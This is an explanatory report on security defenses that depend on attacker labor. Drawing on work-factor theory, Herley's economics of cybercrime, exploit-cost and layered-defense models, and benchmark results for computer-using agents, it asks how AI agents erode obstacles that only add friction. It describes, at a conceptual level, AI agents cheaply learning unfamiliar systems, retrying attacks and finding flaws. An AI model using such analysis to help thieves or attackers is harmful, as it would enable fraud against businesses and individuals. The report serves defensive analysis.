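# Security defenses that depend on attacker labor, and what computer-using AI agents do to them

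## What it means for a defense to rest on attacker labor

In computer security, a labor-based defense is a protection that would stop few attackers if they had unlimited skilled labor. For example, a wholesaler might still run its purchasing on software from the 1990s. The screens show unlabeled fields and four-letter codes, the function keys do different things on different pages, and the only manual is in a drawer. A criminal who stole an employee's password could log in, but would then have to spend days working out how an order becomes a payment, and that knowledge would be useless against a company that runs different software. Most criminals would find this too much work for the likely gain, so the system goes unattacked, and its owner may come to think it is safe.

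Nobody designed that protection, and it depends on the price of a capable person's time. Computer-using agents change that price. These are AI systems that operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard (researchers also call them GUI agents, after "graphical user interface"), and companies already sell them for this kind of chore. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a partnership with a contracting-software company to train agents that understand a company's business rules and carry out long procedures in specialized programs. An agent that can learn a purchasing system for its owner can presumably learn one for a thief. It then matters how much of the protection remains when labor gets cheap.

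### Work factor and Kerckhoffs's principle

The work factor of a protection is the effort needed to get past it, compared with the resources an attacker has. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates the idea with a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. A person typing one guess every five seconds at a terminal would need about 26 days without sleep to try them all. A computer trying a million a second would need less than half a second, so the password's strength depends on whether a person or a computer does the guessing.

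Saltzer and Schroeder had doubts about the idea, though, and kept it out of their main list of eight principles. It was one of two ideas from physical security that they thought applied only "imperfectly" to computers, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later summary. A safe-maker can state how many minutes of drilling a door will withstand, but many computer protections have no such figure. If a program checks permissions correctly, an attacker can't get past the check by systematic trying. The attacker has to wait for an accident, such as a hardware failure, or look for a mistake in the program, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

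Kerckhoffs's principle is older and stricter. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in France, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The days a thief would spend learning the screens in the wholesaler's system count as protection on a work-factor view, but not under Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires the defender to assume that the thief already has the manual.

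In fairness to the wholesaler, Kerckhoffs was writing about ciphers that whole armies use, and their designs leak sooner or later. The design of an unusual program used in a single office leaks much more slowly. The program's obscurity probably did keep thieves away, as long as a person had to do the work of studying it.

### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) drew a related distinction in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a report by Anthropic researchers on one of the company's own models. They separated defenses that make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible" from defenses that impose hard barriers. They argued that defenses that rely mainly on friction may become considerably weaker, because language models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They considered hard barriers still worth having and gave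 two examples from operating systems: address randomization, and a rule that no region of memory may be both writable and executable.

Friction is an obstacle that makes an attack slow or tedious but not impossible. A hard barrier is one that effort alone does not remove, such as an unguessable secret or a missing permission.

Carlini and colleagues stated this as a belief about the future, and their results only partly test it. The model scanned the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, several thousand times. It found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a working attack, which the researchers credit to the kernel's layered defenses. It did gain full control when it started from an ordinary account on the machine. The researchers did not measure how much of the kernel's resistance to remote attacks came from friction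 and how much from hard barriers.

### The free-labor test

One way to sort defenses is to ask what would still stop an attack if the attacker had unlimited skilled labor. Kerckhoffs made a similar assumption about knowledge, that the enemy already knows the system's design. The wholesaler's awkward screens would not stop a thief who already has a working password, but a thief without one would still have to get past the password check. If the system accepts connections only from inside the warehouse, the thief would still have to get onto that network. And if every large payment needs approval from a second employee's account, stolen access to the first account would not be enough.

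Labor here covers three kinds of work. An attacker may have to learn an unfamiliar target, as with the purchasing screens. They may have to carry out simple but tedious steps, such as copying thousands of records one page at a time. Or they may have to pass as a person, by keeping up a believable conversation with a clerk or by solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

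Other costs survive when labor is free:

- Guessing a secret. Engineers measure the difficulty as entropy, the number of bits an attacker would have to guess, and n bits give 2ⁿ possibilities. The four-letter password has just under 19 bits. A random 128-bit key, attacked at a trillion guesses a second, would take more than five billion billion years on average.
- Money, such as a deposit or a fee for every message sent.
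- Scarce identities. A worker who costs nothing still cannot conjure up a second passport or a bank account in good standing.
- Exposure. Each attempt leaves traces, and may end in a closed account or an arrest.
- Physical presence, where somebody has to stand at a counter or plug in a device.
- Waiting. A three-day hold on payments to a new supplier lasts three days however many workers the thief has.

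This division of costs is the report's own, not one used by Saltzer and Schroeder or by Carlini and colleagues. Some cases don't fit neatly into one category, and exposure is the hardest to place. A thief who needs two weeks inside the purchasing system gives the wholesaler two weeks to notice. If an agent does the same work in an afternoon, the wholesaler is less likely to notice, even though its monitoring is as good as before. Reducing the labor an attack requires can therefore reduce exposure too, even though exposure is not itself labor.

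Calling a defense a hard barrier also assumes that it was built correctly, which the test does not check. A correct permission check passes the test, but the program that carries out the check may contain mistakes, and looking for them takes labor. Saltzer and Schroeder could not put a number on this indirect route. Carlini and colleagues report that their model found weaknesses in some of the world's most popular cryptography libraries, and they trace all of them to implementation errors.

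The test describes a limiting case in which labor is free. In practice, somebody pays for the computing, so a defense that fails the test can still deter thieves for years if what it protects is worth little enough. How close the real world is to that limit depends on what the agents can do and how much they cost to use.

### How a computer-using agent works

An AI model by itself only takes in input and produces output. To make it act, developers put it inside a program that *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) calls an agent wrapper. The wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools with descriptions. The model replies with either a finished answer or a structured request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the wrapper runs the tool and sends back the result. This repeats until the model has what it needs to answer.

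A computer-using agent's main tools are a screenshot, a mouse and a keyboard. The wrapper captures an image of the screen, and the model reads it and chooses an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing a line of text. The wrapper performs the action and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, ran agents this way with a three-second pause after each action and a limit of 500 steps per task. Some models can order several actions from one screenshot. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, needed about 103 rounds per task with such batching and about 190 without it.

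Older automation mostly relies on connectors, which are programs that communicate with an application through its API, a set of commands that the application offers to other programs. A programmer has to write a separate connector for each application. Many old internal systems have no API, but any program that people use has a screen. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, describes OpenAI's September 2026 model as moving through browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does, with no dedicated integration for each one. Rescorla likewise describes browser agents as operating the browser just as if the user were at the keyboard.

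For the wholesaler, this removes a protection that was easy to overlook. The odd screens slowed people down, and they also made automation not worthwhile, since no thief would write a custom program to rob one company. A general agent needs no custom program, but it has only its operator's access, so a missing password is as much of an obstacle to the agent as to the thief.

### Scores, costs and failures in late 2026

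The original OSWorld benchmark gives an AI a real desktop and checks the state of the machine at the end. Each task takes a person about two minutes, and people completed roughly 72% of the tasks in its creators' trials. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which tracks a checked version of the benchmark, shows that in August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% using only the visible interface. The best system of any kind reached 90.2%, so short desktop tasks are close to solved.

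Long tasks are harder for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of about 27 checkpoints each. In the researchers' own runs in June 2026, the best agent scored 54.8% when given partial credit for the checkpoints it reached, and 20.6% when only tasks with everything right counted. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists much higher figures for later models.

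| System | Partial score | Strict score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, its maker and a co-author of the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | OpenAI, on the offline part of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
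| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, its maker |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors |

The rows are not a fair ranking, because releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading and several companies tested their own products, but the trend is still clear. Steel.dev has no entry yet for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, both newer than anything in the table, so the best figure in December 2026 may well be higher than the table shows.

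Agents have also become faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task in simulated runs, compared with about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which also scored lower.

In the June tests, an attempt cost between $2.40 and $76 on average, depending on the model. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the share of tasks the agent finishes gives a fairer comparison with human labor. For Claude Opus 4.8, this is $72.40 / 0.206, or about $350 per finished task. For Simular's agent, which costs $15.70 per attempt, it is about $56. A person paid $50 an hour would cost about $80 for the median task. By this rough estimate, agents went from several times the price of a clerk to somewhat below it within months. The estimate is rough because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again, and someone has to check which tasks were finished correctly.

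List prices are a poor guide to what a job costs. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (Willison, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, 2026). But OpenAI's figures, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), put Astra slightly ahead of Fable on a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam, at 5% of the cost. Two models with the same token prices can evidently differ twentyfold in the cost of a job. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that its models get better results on demanding tasks while writing fewer tokens. The cost comparison is weak evidence about screen work in particular, because it is a vendor's comparison with a rival and only about a third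 of the exam's public tasks use graphical software as the main tool.

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, which is close to the wholesaler's case, the agent has to file an expense claim in an outdated reimbursement portal. It must find the right account codes in a policy document, match receipts against bank charges, recover the employee's details from an earlier report, and react to an email that arrives halfway through. Agents were able to use the unfamiliar portal, and they read the rules, checked the charges and submitted the claim. But they often failed to get every detail right, and the claims they submitted could contain wrong fields or lack documents.

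In similar failures, the agents lost track of instructions, ignored messages that changed the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them. They also mistimed their actions. On a hotel booking page with a moving pop-up, an agent would aim at the close button and click after the button had moved. People handle that without thinking, and in general only 11% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. Long tasks were also a problem. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison finished any task longer than 163 minutes. These findings describe the models of June 2026. The later scores suggest that some of these weaknesses have since shrunk, but they don't show which ones.

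Agents' errors give defenders some protection, but defenders don't control the error rate, and it is hard to say how much they should rely on it. An employee filing an expense claim needs every field to be right, whereas a thief trying many companies may need only one success. Still, failed attempts leave traces, and an agent that makes mistakes in an unfamiliar system may well alert the defender.

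### Agents that work in code

Much of the evidence about AI and security comes from agents that type commands into a terminal and read and write code, without ever looking at a screen. Carlini and colleagues, for example, placed a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and let Claude Mythos Preview experiment there through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Such an agent has an easier time in some respects. Text is exact and does not move while the model is working. Mistakes show up quickly. For the memory errors that made up most of the published findings, the researchers had a tool that reliably separated real flaws from false reports. An agent filling in a reimbursement form has no such check, and a form with the wrong account code may go through without an error message. This difference may partly explain why agents look so much more capable in code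 than on the desktop, although neither group of researchers tested that.

So results from one setting are only a rough guide to the other. A model that finds flaws in an operating system might still struggle to use the wholesaler's order screen. A high score on OSWorld 2.0 shows skill at office work, but the benchmark includes no attacks.

The two kinds of agent are also becoming more alike. In the *OSWorld 2.0* runs, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and APIs, even though the tasks were about using a desktop. Claude Opus 4.7 spent roughly 37% on code and the same share on the screen. Across 216 runs of these two models, agents that hit an obstacle went around the visible interface in about a third of tasks. An awkward screen slows down only an agent that has to use it. Neither set of experiments covers the wholesaler's situation, in which an intruder's agent has a stolen password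 and faces an internal system it has never seen.

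## How attacker costs decide which targets are attacked

Most internet users ignore most security advice, yet few come to harm in any given year. Herley's Microsoft Research paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, tries to explain why. The explanation also fits the wholesaler, whose purchasing system went unattacked for years although a stolen password would have been enough to get in.

Herley pointed out that there are too few attackers to try every known attack on every user. About two billion people were online at the time, so even two million criminals would have had a thousand users each to get through. Security engineers traditionally overlook this limit when they picture one defender facing one attacker who tries every known attack until something works, which implies that a defender who leaves any gap should expect to lose. Agents weaken Herley's argument on this point, because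 if each of those criminals ran a thousand agents, there would be one agent for every user.

### Profit and scale

Having enough agents is no reason to use them, however. Herley's main answer concerns money, and it starts from a condition that any financially motivated attack has to meet:

E{G} − C > 0

Criminals weigh the average gain from an attack, counting attacks that fail, against its cost, which covers finding the target and turning access into cash as well as breaking in. If attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack everyone all the time. Because every attack costs something, they leave most people alone, including many who would be easy to rob.

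Some attacks get around the cost by spreading it over a huge number of people. Herley called an attack scalable if

C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

where C(N) is the total cost of attacking N people and ≪ means "much less than". Spam is the obvious case. If a million messages cost $1,000 to send (an invented figure), two million might cost $1,050. Any attack that needs effort for each target fails the condition, and most kinds of attack do. It takes about twice as long to research the school histories of two people, in order to answer their security questions, as it does for one.

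Attackers who work on one person at a time therefore reach far fewer people and need more from each. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) adds that wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of people in the US have more than the average. An attacker who needs victims with above-average wealth doesn't attack the other 98%.

An agent might attack one wholesaler's purchasing system for tens of dollars of computing, while a skilled person would need several days. The attack is still not scalable in the strict sense, because attacking twice as many wholesalers doubles the computing bill, but that matters much less when the bill for each target is so low.

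### Telling good targets from bad

An attacker who can't afford to attack everyone has to choose, and nobody can see from outside which targets will pay. Herley called a target viable if the attack would succeed and the attacker could also turn the result into money. The attacker has only clues, such as a person's address or occupation. To make a profit, the attacker must choose well enough that

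tp/fp ≥ T/d

- d is the density of viable targets, meaning their share of the population.
- T is the share of attacks that must pay off for the attacker to stay in profit.
- tp, the true positive rate, is the share of viable targets that the attacker picks.
- fp, the false positive rate, is the share of non-viable targets that the attacker picks by mistake.

In a population of N people, the attacker attacks d·tp·N viable targets and roughly fp·N others. As long as successes are rare, about d·tp/fp of the attacks succeed, so the condition is that this fraction is at least T.

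In Herley's example, 1 person in 10,000 is viable and 1 attempt in 20 must pay off. T/d is (1/20) / (1/10,000), or 500, so the attacker needs clues that are 500 times more common among viable targets than among the rest. An address and a job title are unlikely to distinguish targets that well. For comparison, Herley cites figures for mammograms that give a ratio of about 14.5, after decades of research and millions of known cases.

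If attempts become 100 times cheaper and a success brings in as much as before, the attacker can break even with 1 success in 2,000, and T/d falls to 5. Clues much weaker than a mammogram would then be enough for choosing targets. If attempts became 500 times cheaper, the ratio would fall to 1, and the attacker could attack everyone without choosing targets.

The effect on potential victims is larger than the drop from 500 to 5 suggests. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley considered an attacker who, when shown one viable and one non-viable person, can tell which is which 90% of the time. This attacker makes the most profit by going after 81.8% of viable targets if the odds are good enough, but only 0.19% if they are much worse. Herley did not work out the case of 1 in 10,000, but the same curve gives about 0.5% at the original cost and about 50% after the hundredfold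 cut.

This also explains why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria, the question in the paper's title. Every reply to a scam email leads to hours of correspondence for the scammer, so an absurd story about West African riches saves time by putting off everyone except the most gullible. A scammer whose AI agent handles the correspondence has less need to screen people this way.

Attempts that take little labor also help attackers learn whom to target. Herley described how attackers can get stuck when viable targets are rare, because they have to find many victims before they can learn what victims have in common. An attacker who can make thousands of failed attempts can still find enough victims to learn this.

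The analysis so far assumes that the attacker's gain is fixed, which probably overstates it. If thousands of thieves discover the same opportunity, they compete for the same victims, and banks and software companies start to notice. Herley makes this point about scalable attacks, which are hard to hide because they reach so many people.

### How many victims an attack needs

Before attacking anyone, somebody has to find a flaw in the software and build an exploit, which is a working way to make use of it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, treat this as a cost that the attacker pays once:

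value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − development cost

An attack breaks even when the number of victims equals the development cost divided by the profit per victim. Suppose an exploit costs $50,000 to develop and earns $5 per victim. It needs 10,000 victims to break even, but only 100 if the development cost falls to $500. A program with 3,000 users therefore becomes worth attacking at the lower cost, though it wasn't at the higher one, even if it had many vulnerabilities.

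Carlini and colleagues use the model to explain why criminals have mostly ignored little-used software. A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attacking the popular program is more profitable. They also explain why criminals treat victims alike. An attacker could go wide, with the same crude attack on millions of people, or deep, with a careful attack on one bank, but human labor was too expensive to do both at once. They expected language models to let attackers do both, and supported this with experiments on little-used software and on extortion tailored to each victim.

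In the wholesaler's case, there are fewer victims, but each one yields more money. Suppose a false payment brings in $5,000. If the attack costs $50,000 to develop, the thief needs ten wholesalers that run the same old program just to break even, and there may not be ten. If development costs $500, the thief makes a profit from a single wholesaler.

How far the cost will fall is uncertain, but a hundredfold drop is plausible. In the tests by Carlini and colleagues, a cheap 2024 model picked out secrets from a collection of emails more precisely than the original GPT-4, at a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. They also assumed that models were still worse than experts at finding and exploiting flaws, so the danger was mainly to obscure software. The 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview suggest that this assumption is already out of date and that development costs are now falling for popular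 software as well.

### Failed attempts and cheap retries

Agents still fail often at long tasks, which may make them seem too unreliable for thieves to use. They fail partly because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers can tolerate errors, because if 10% of attempted exploits fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This somewhat understates the loss when profits are thin, because the development cost stays the same. An attack that would bring in $60,000 and cost $50,000 loses 60% of its profit if its income falls by a tenth. Their main point still holds, because a thief can walk away from a failed attempt.

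A thief can also try again after failing. The best strict score in the June 2026 runs of *OSWorld 2.0* was close to 20%. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). When an attempt costs a few dollars and failure has no other consequences, a low success rate adds only a modest expense.

The defender's best reply is to make failure cost something. Suppose that one failed attempt in four leads the wholesaler to notice and shut the thief out for good. If q is the chance that an attempt succeeds and f is the chance that a failure ends the campaign, the thief eventually succeeds with probability

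q / (q + (1 − q) · f)

For q = 0.2 and f = 0.25, this is 50%, however many times the thief retries. With f = 0, it would be 100%. The thief can still move on to another company unless the first one warns the others.

### Many attempts against several layers

Most organizations don't rely on a single protection. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modeled what happens when very large numbers of AI attackers meet several layers of defense. In the simplest version, the chance that at least one attempt gets past every layer is

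L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

where p is the chance that an attempt passes any one layer, n is the number of layers and N is the number of independent attempts.

If each of five layers of defense lets through one attempt in ten, a single attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing all five, but 100,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. A sixth layer of the same quality lowers this to about 10%, and a seventh to about 1%. Lohn concludes that a few more layers can make up for an enormous increase in attacks, because each added layer offsets a multiplication of the number of attempts.

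That conclusion holds only if the layers keep their strength. If two of the five provided only friction and agents pass through them unhindered, three are left, and 1,000 attempts are enough for the same 63%. An organization could lose most of its protection this way without changing anything in its systems.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but they usually aren't. As Lohn notes, worms and networks of hijacked computers repeat the same technique, so against a given target they typically all fail or all succeed. A hundred thousand identical attempts therefore have about the same chance of success as one. AI could add variety, but copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and a defender who spots one attempt may be able to block the others. The layers may not be independent either, which helps the attacker, because one stolen administrator's password can open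 several at once.

Attackers that learn are more worrying. In another version of the model, a layer stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, so the attacker can work through the layers one at a time. Breaking the same five layers then takes about 45 failed attempts on average instead of roughly 100,000, and the defender's chances depend mostly on detection. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, an attacker who needs 45 attempts has about a 10% chance of finishing undetected. With ten such attackers, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. In Lohn's example of a stronger defense, the detection rate is still 5%, but there are 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break. Even 100,000 learning attackers would together have less than a 5% chance of achieving at least one breach.

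Lohn offered these models as simplifications for thinking about scale and did not fit them to records of real attacks. Nobody knows p for a typical company, or how p changes when the attacker is an agent.

### Do attackers really avoid work?

These arguments assume that attackers consider their costs. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) tested that assumption on attacks that security software had recorded. In their model, criminals who attack large numbers of machines pay a large sum to build each new exploit and very little to keep using it. Income from an exploit shrinks as owners fix their systems, and the attackers' best plan is to keep using it until it stops earning enough, then build another.

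The model makes three testable predictions. Attackers should use only one exploit for each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and wait a long time before introducing a new exploit. An attacker who used every available flaw, as in the traditional picture, would do none of these things.

The data came from the antivirus company Symantec and covered more than a million machines, each for up to three years. The researchers measured the time between pairs of attacks on the same machine and checked whether both attacks used the same flaw. They had about 2.3 million observations and controlled for factors such as the machine's country and how often it was attacked.

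The results largely matched the predictions. Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common for every type of software. Attackers favored flaws that were easy to exploit and flaws that gave them a great deal of control. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

The main exception is the browser Internet Explorer 7, in which attackers used two different flaws. Allodi and colleagues examined the code and found that the second exploit was essentially a rearranged copy of the first. Attackers made it because it took almost no extra work. In the model, too, attackers may use any flaw at any time as the cost of a new exploit approaches zero. One pair of flaws is weak evidence, but it suggests what cheap labor might do more generally.

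The study is also limited because its data date from 2013 or earlier and come from one company's customers. The measured factors explain only about 13% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Another possible reason attackers were slow is that few people had the skill to write exploits. The study considers this unlikely because many sellers were competing in underground markets. The distinction matters less here, because agents that can write exploits would relieve a shortage of experts as well as a reluctance to work.

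### What happened when flaws became cheap to find

2026 offers a partial test, because AI made flaws much easier to find. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by November 13 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*), while another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Yet the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

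The steady share of known flaws that attackers exploit is partly good news, because they still pass over more than 98% of them, as work-averse attackers would. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) describes VulnCheck figures from July, which show that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

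Applying the 1.4% share to both years gives roughly 670 exploited flaws in 2025 and 1,400 by mid-November 2026, because the total number of flaws doubled. If criminals had already been working at full capacity and had gained nothing from AI, the number of exploited flaws should have stayed about the same and the share should have halved.

Other counts disagree about the size of the increase:

| Who counted | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
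|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | more than doubled | share steady at about 1.4% |
| Cisco Talos | up 105% in a year | additions to the US government's list up 37% |
| Google | from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August | 141 in eight months, against 127 in all of 2025 |

The Talos figures in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) imply that the exploited share fell. The Google figures in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) cover only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that exploitation grew by almost 100%, which is closer to what VulnCheck reports.

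There is also reason to distrust the percentage of published flaws that are exploited. More organizations may now issue the official identifiers for flaws, so the number of published flaws would have grown somewhat even if nobody had found more of them. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, deliberately omits the percentage. The number of exploited flaws is more reliable, and it is rising in every count. None of the counts measures how many victims each flaw produced or how much of the rise was due to AI.

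### Turning access into money

Herley thought that getting money out of a stolen account was often harder than getting into it. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need money mules, people who receive the stolen money in their own accounts and send it on by a method that can't be reversed, often without knowing they are part of a fraud. A mule can usually handle only one or two transfers before the bank notices, so a thief with a million stolen passwords and ten mules can empty about twenty accounts.

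Prices on criminal markets fit this account. Herley cites reports that stolen bank credentials sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Buyers would pay far more if they could easily withdraw the money. Control of a thousand hijacked computers in rich countries sold for $100 to $180. One network that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million, a modest sum for its size.

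Attackers' need to receive and keep the money protects the wholesaler, even if its purchasing screens are no longer an obstacle. An agent may learn the purchasing system in an afternoon and create a convincing supplier, but the payment has to go to a bank account that somebody owns. Agents could help persuade people to become money mules, but they can't supply the accounts themselves or stop a bank from reversing a transfer.

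The bottleneck limits some crimes more than others, and Herley's evidence is more than a decade old. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, avoids much of the problem because the victim sends the money. Herley mentioned it only as a possible strategy that worked best on people without backups. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues described it as popular among criminals, with a high expected profit per victim and a ready market in tools for collecting the ransom. Cheaper access is much more likely to lead to more crime when a thief can make the victim pay directly.

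## Differences between systems as protection

The wholesaler's purchasing program was safe partly because so few other companies ran it. A thief who learned it could rob one business but would then have to learn another program to rob the next. Security researchers have debated since at least 2003 whether such differences between systems make computers safer. They focused mostly on worms and Windows, but much of their reasoning also applies to old purchasing software like the wholesaler's.

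### The monoculture debate

A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects all of them. The word comes from farming, and the usual example is the Irish famine of the 1840s, when a single disease destroyed genetically identical potatoes across the country.

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied the idea to Microsoft Windows, which then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the US. They thought that only two kinds of attack could harm a whole society. One hits a unique and indispensable target, such as the computer that handles emergency calls. A country can identify and guard such targets. The other is a cascade, in which each captured machine attacks others. The worms Nimda and Slammer spread fast because the next computer was usually vulnerable to the same attack.

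Spare machines don't help against a cascade if they all have the same flaw. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted governments to depend less on a single operating system, much as farmers grow more than one crop. The trade association that published their work had warned about Microsoft during the antitrust case of the 1990s, but it said they had reached their conclusions independently.

Geer restated the case in a short exchange with Dave Aucsmith, *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). He wrote that attacks spread most easily between identical machines because "no decision-making is required". He also thought the real measure of a virus writer's success was "the labor cost of revisiting infected machines later". In both remarks, he assumed that an attacker's judgment and time are scarce.

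Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money. A company with several platforms has to buy, run and maintain all of them, and develop its custom applications separately for each. Airlines don't fly as many types of aircraft as possible just in case a design fault grounds one of them.

Schneier signed the 2003 report, but in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) he argued that its reasoning had three flaws. First, machines with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity spreads expertise thin, and one system locked down by experts is safer than two maintained by less expert people. Third, two or three systems provide little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and they may even make a network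 less secure, since a network is often only as secure as its weakest part.

Uniformity can also help defenders directly. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that many copies of one program could share the work of monitoring for attacks and alert each other when one detected an attack. The wholesaler has hardly anyone to share this work with because few others run its program.

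Some of the costs Aucsmith described are labor costs, so agents should make a mixed set of systems cheaper to run as well as to attack. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

### Configuration, technology and trust attacks

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that the usual fear of monocultures oversimplifies. (Fred Schneider is a computer scientist at Cornell, not the Bruce Schneier of the potato argument.) Their analysis grew out of a workshop in October 2007 for the US Air Force, which planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), sorts attacks by who introduced the weakness:

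- A configuration attack uses a mistake in how an administrator or user set up the machine.
- A technology attack uses a programming or design error by the software's maker.
- A trust attack uses a network architect's decision to let one machine trust another.

Uniformity helps against configuration attacks. Setting up a computer securely is difficult, but experts can do it once, carefully, and copy the result everywhere. If thousands of machines all differ, some are very likely to be set up incorrectly. The workshop's participants believed that configuration mistakes were an overwhelming source of weaknesses, but they had no data and suspected that the National Security Agency had some.

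A monoculture makes technology attacks worse, for the reason Geer gave. Birman and Schneider expected attackers to switch to technology attacks once configuration attacks stopped working. They therefore wanted the Air Force to combine its uniform desktops with automatic randomization, which makes small random changes to each copy of a program.

Diversity may increase the risk from trust attacks, contrary to what people expect. Suppose ten machines trust each other completely, and an attacker has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of knowing of a usable flaw in any one kind of software. If all ten machines run the same software, the chance of losing them all is 5%. If they run ten unrelated kinds, the attacker needs a flaw in only one, and the chance of losing them all rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

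Diversity works much better if the machines don't trust each other, because the attacker then needs ten separate flaws to take all ten. The chance of that is about one in ten trillion. The average loss is half a machine whether the ten are identical or different, but diversity makes a total loss very unlikely. Birman and Schneider therefore recommended that the Air Force reduce the trust between machines on the same network.

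The case for uniform, expert-built configurations is probably stronger now than in 2007. Finding the one badly configured machine among thousands takes patience more than brilliance, and agents can do that search with little human labor.

### Do different programs have different flaws?

Diversity limits the damage from a flaw only if other programs don't share it. Engineers of safety-critical systems tested whether separately written programs share flaws in the 1980s because they hoped to use N-version programming, in which several teams each write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. If each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

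In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and all of them then ran on the same million random inputs.

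The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. To see whether the failures were independent, Knight and Leveson calculated the chance that two or more programs would fail on the same input:

P(two or more) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

P₀ is the chance that no program fails on a given input, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. Both are calculated from the programs' individual failure rates, assuming that failures are unrelated. By this formula, two or more programs should have failed on about 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that revisits the experiment. Two or more actually failed on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

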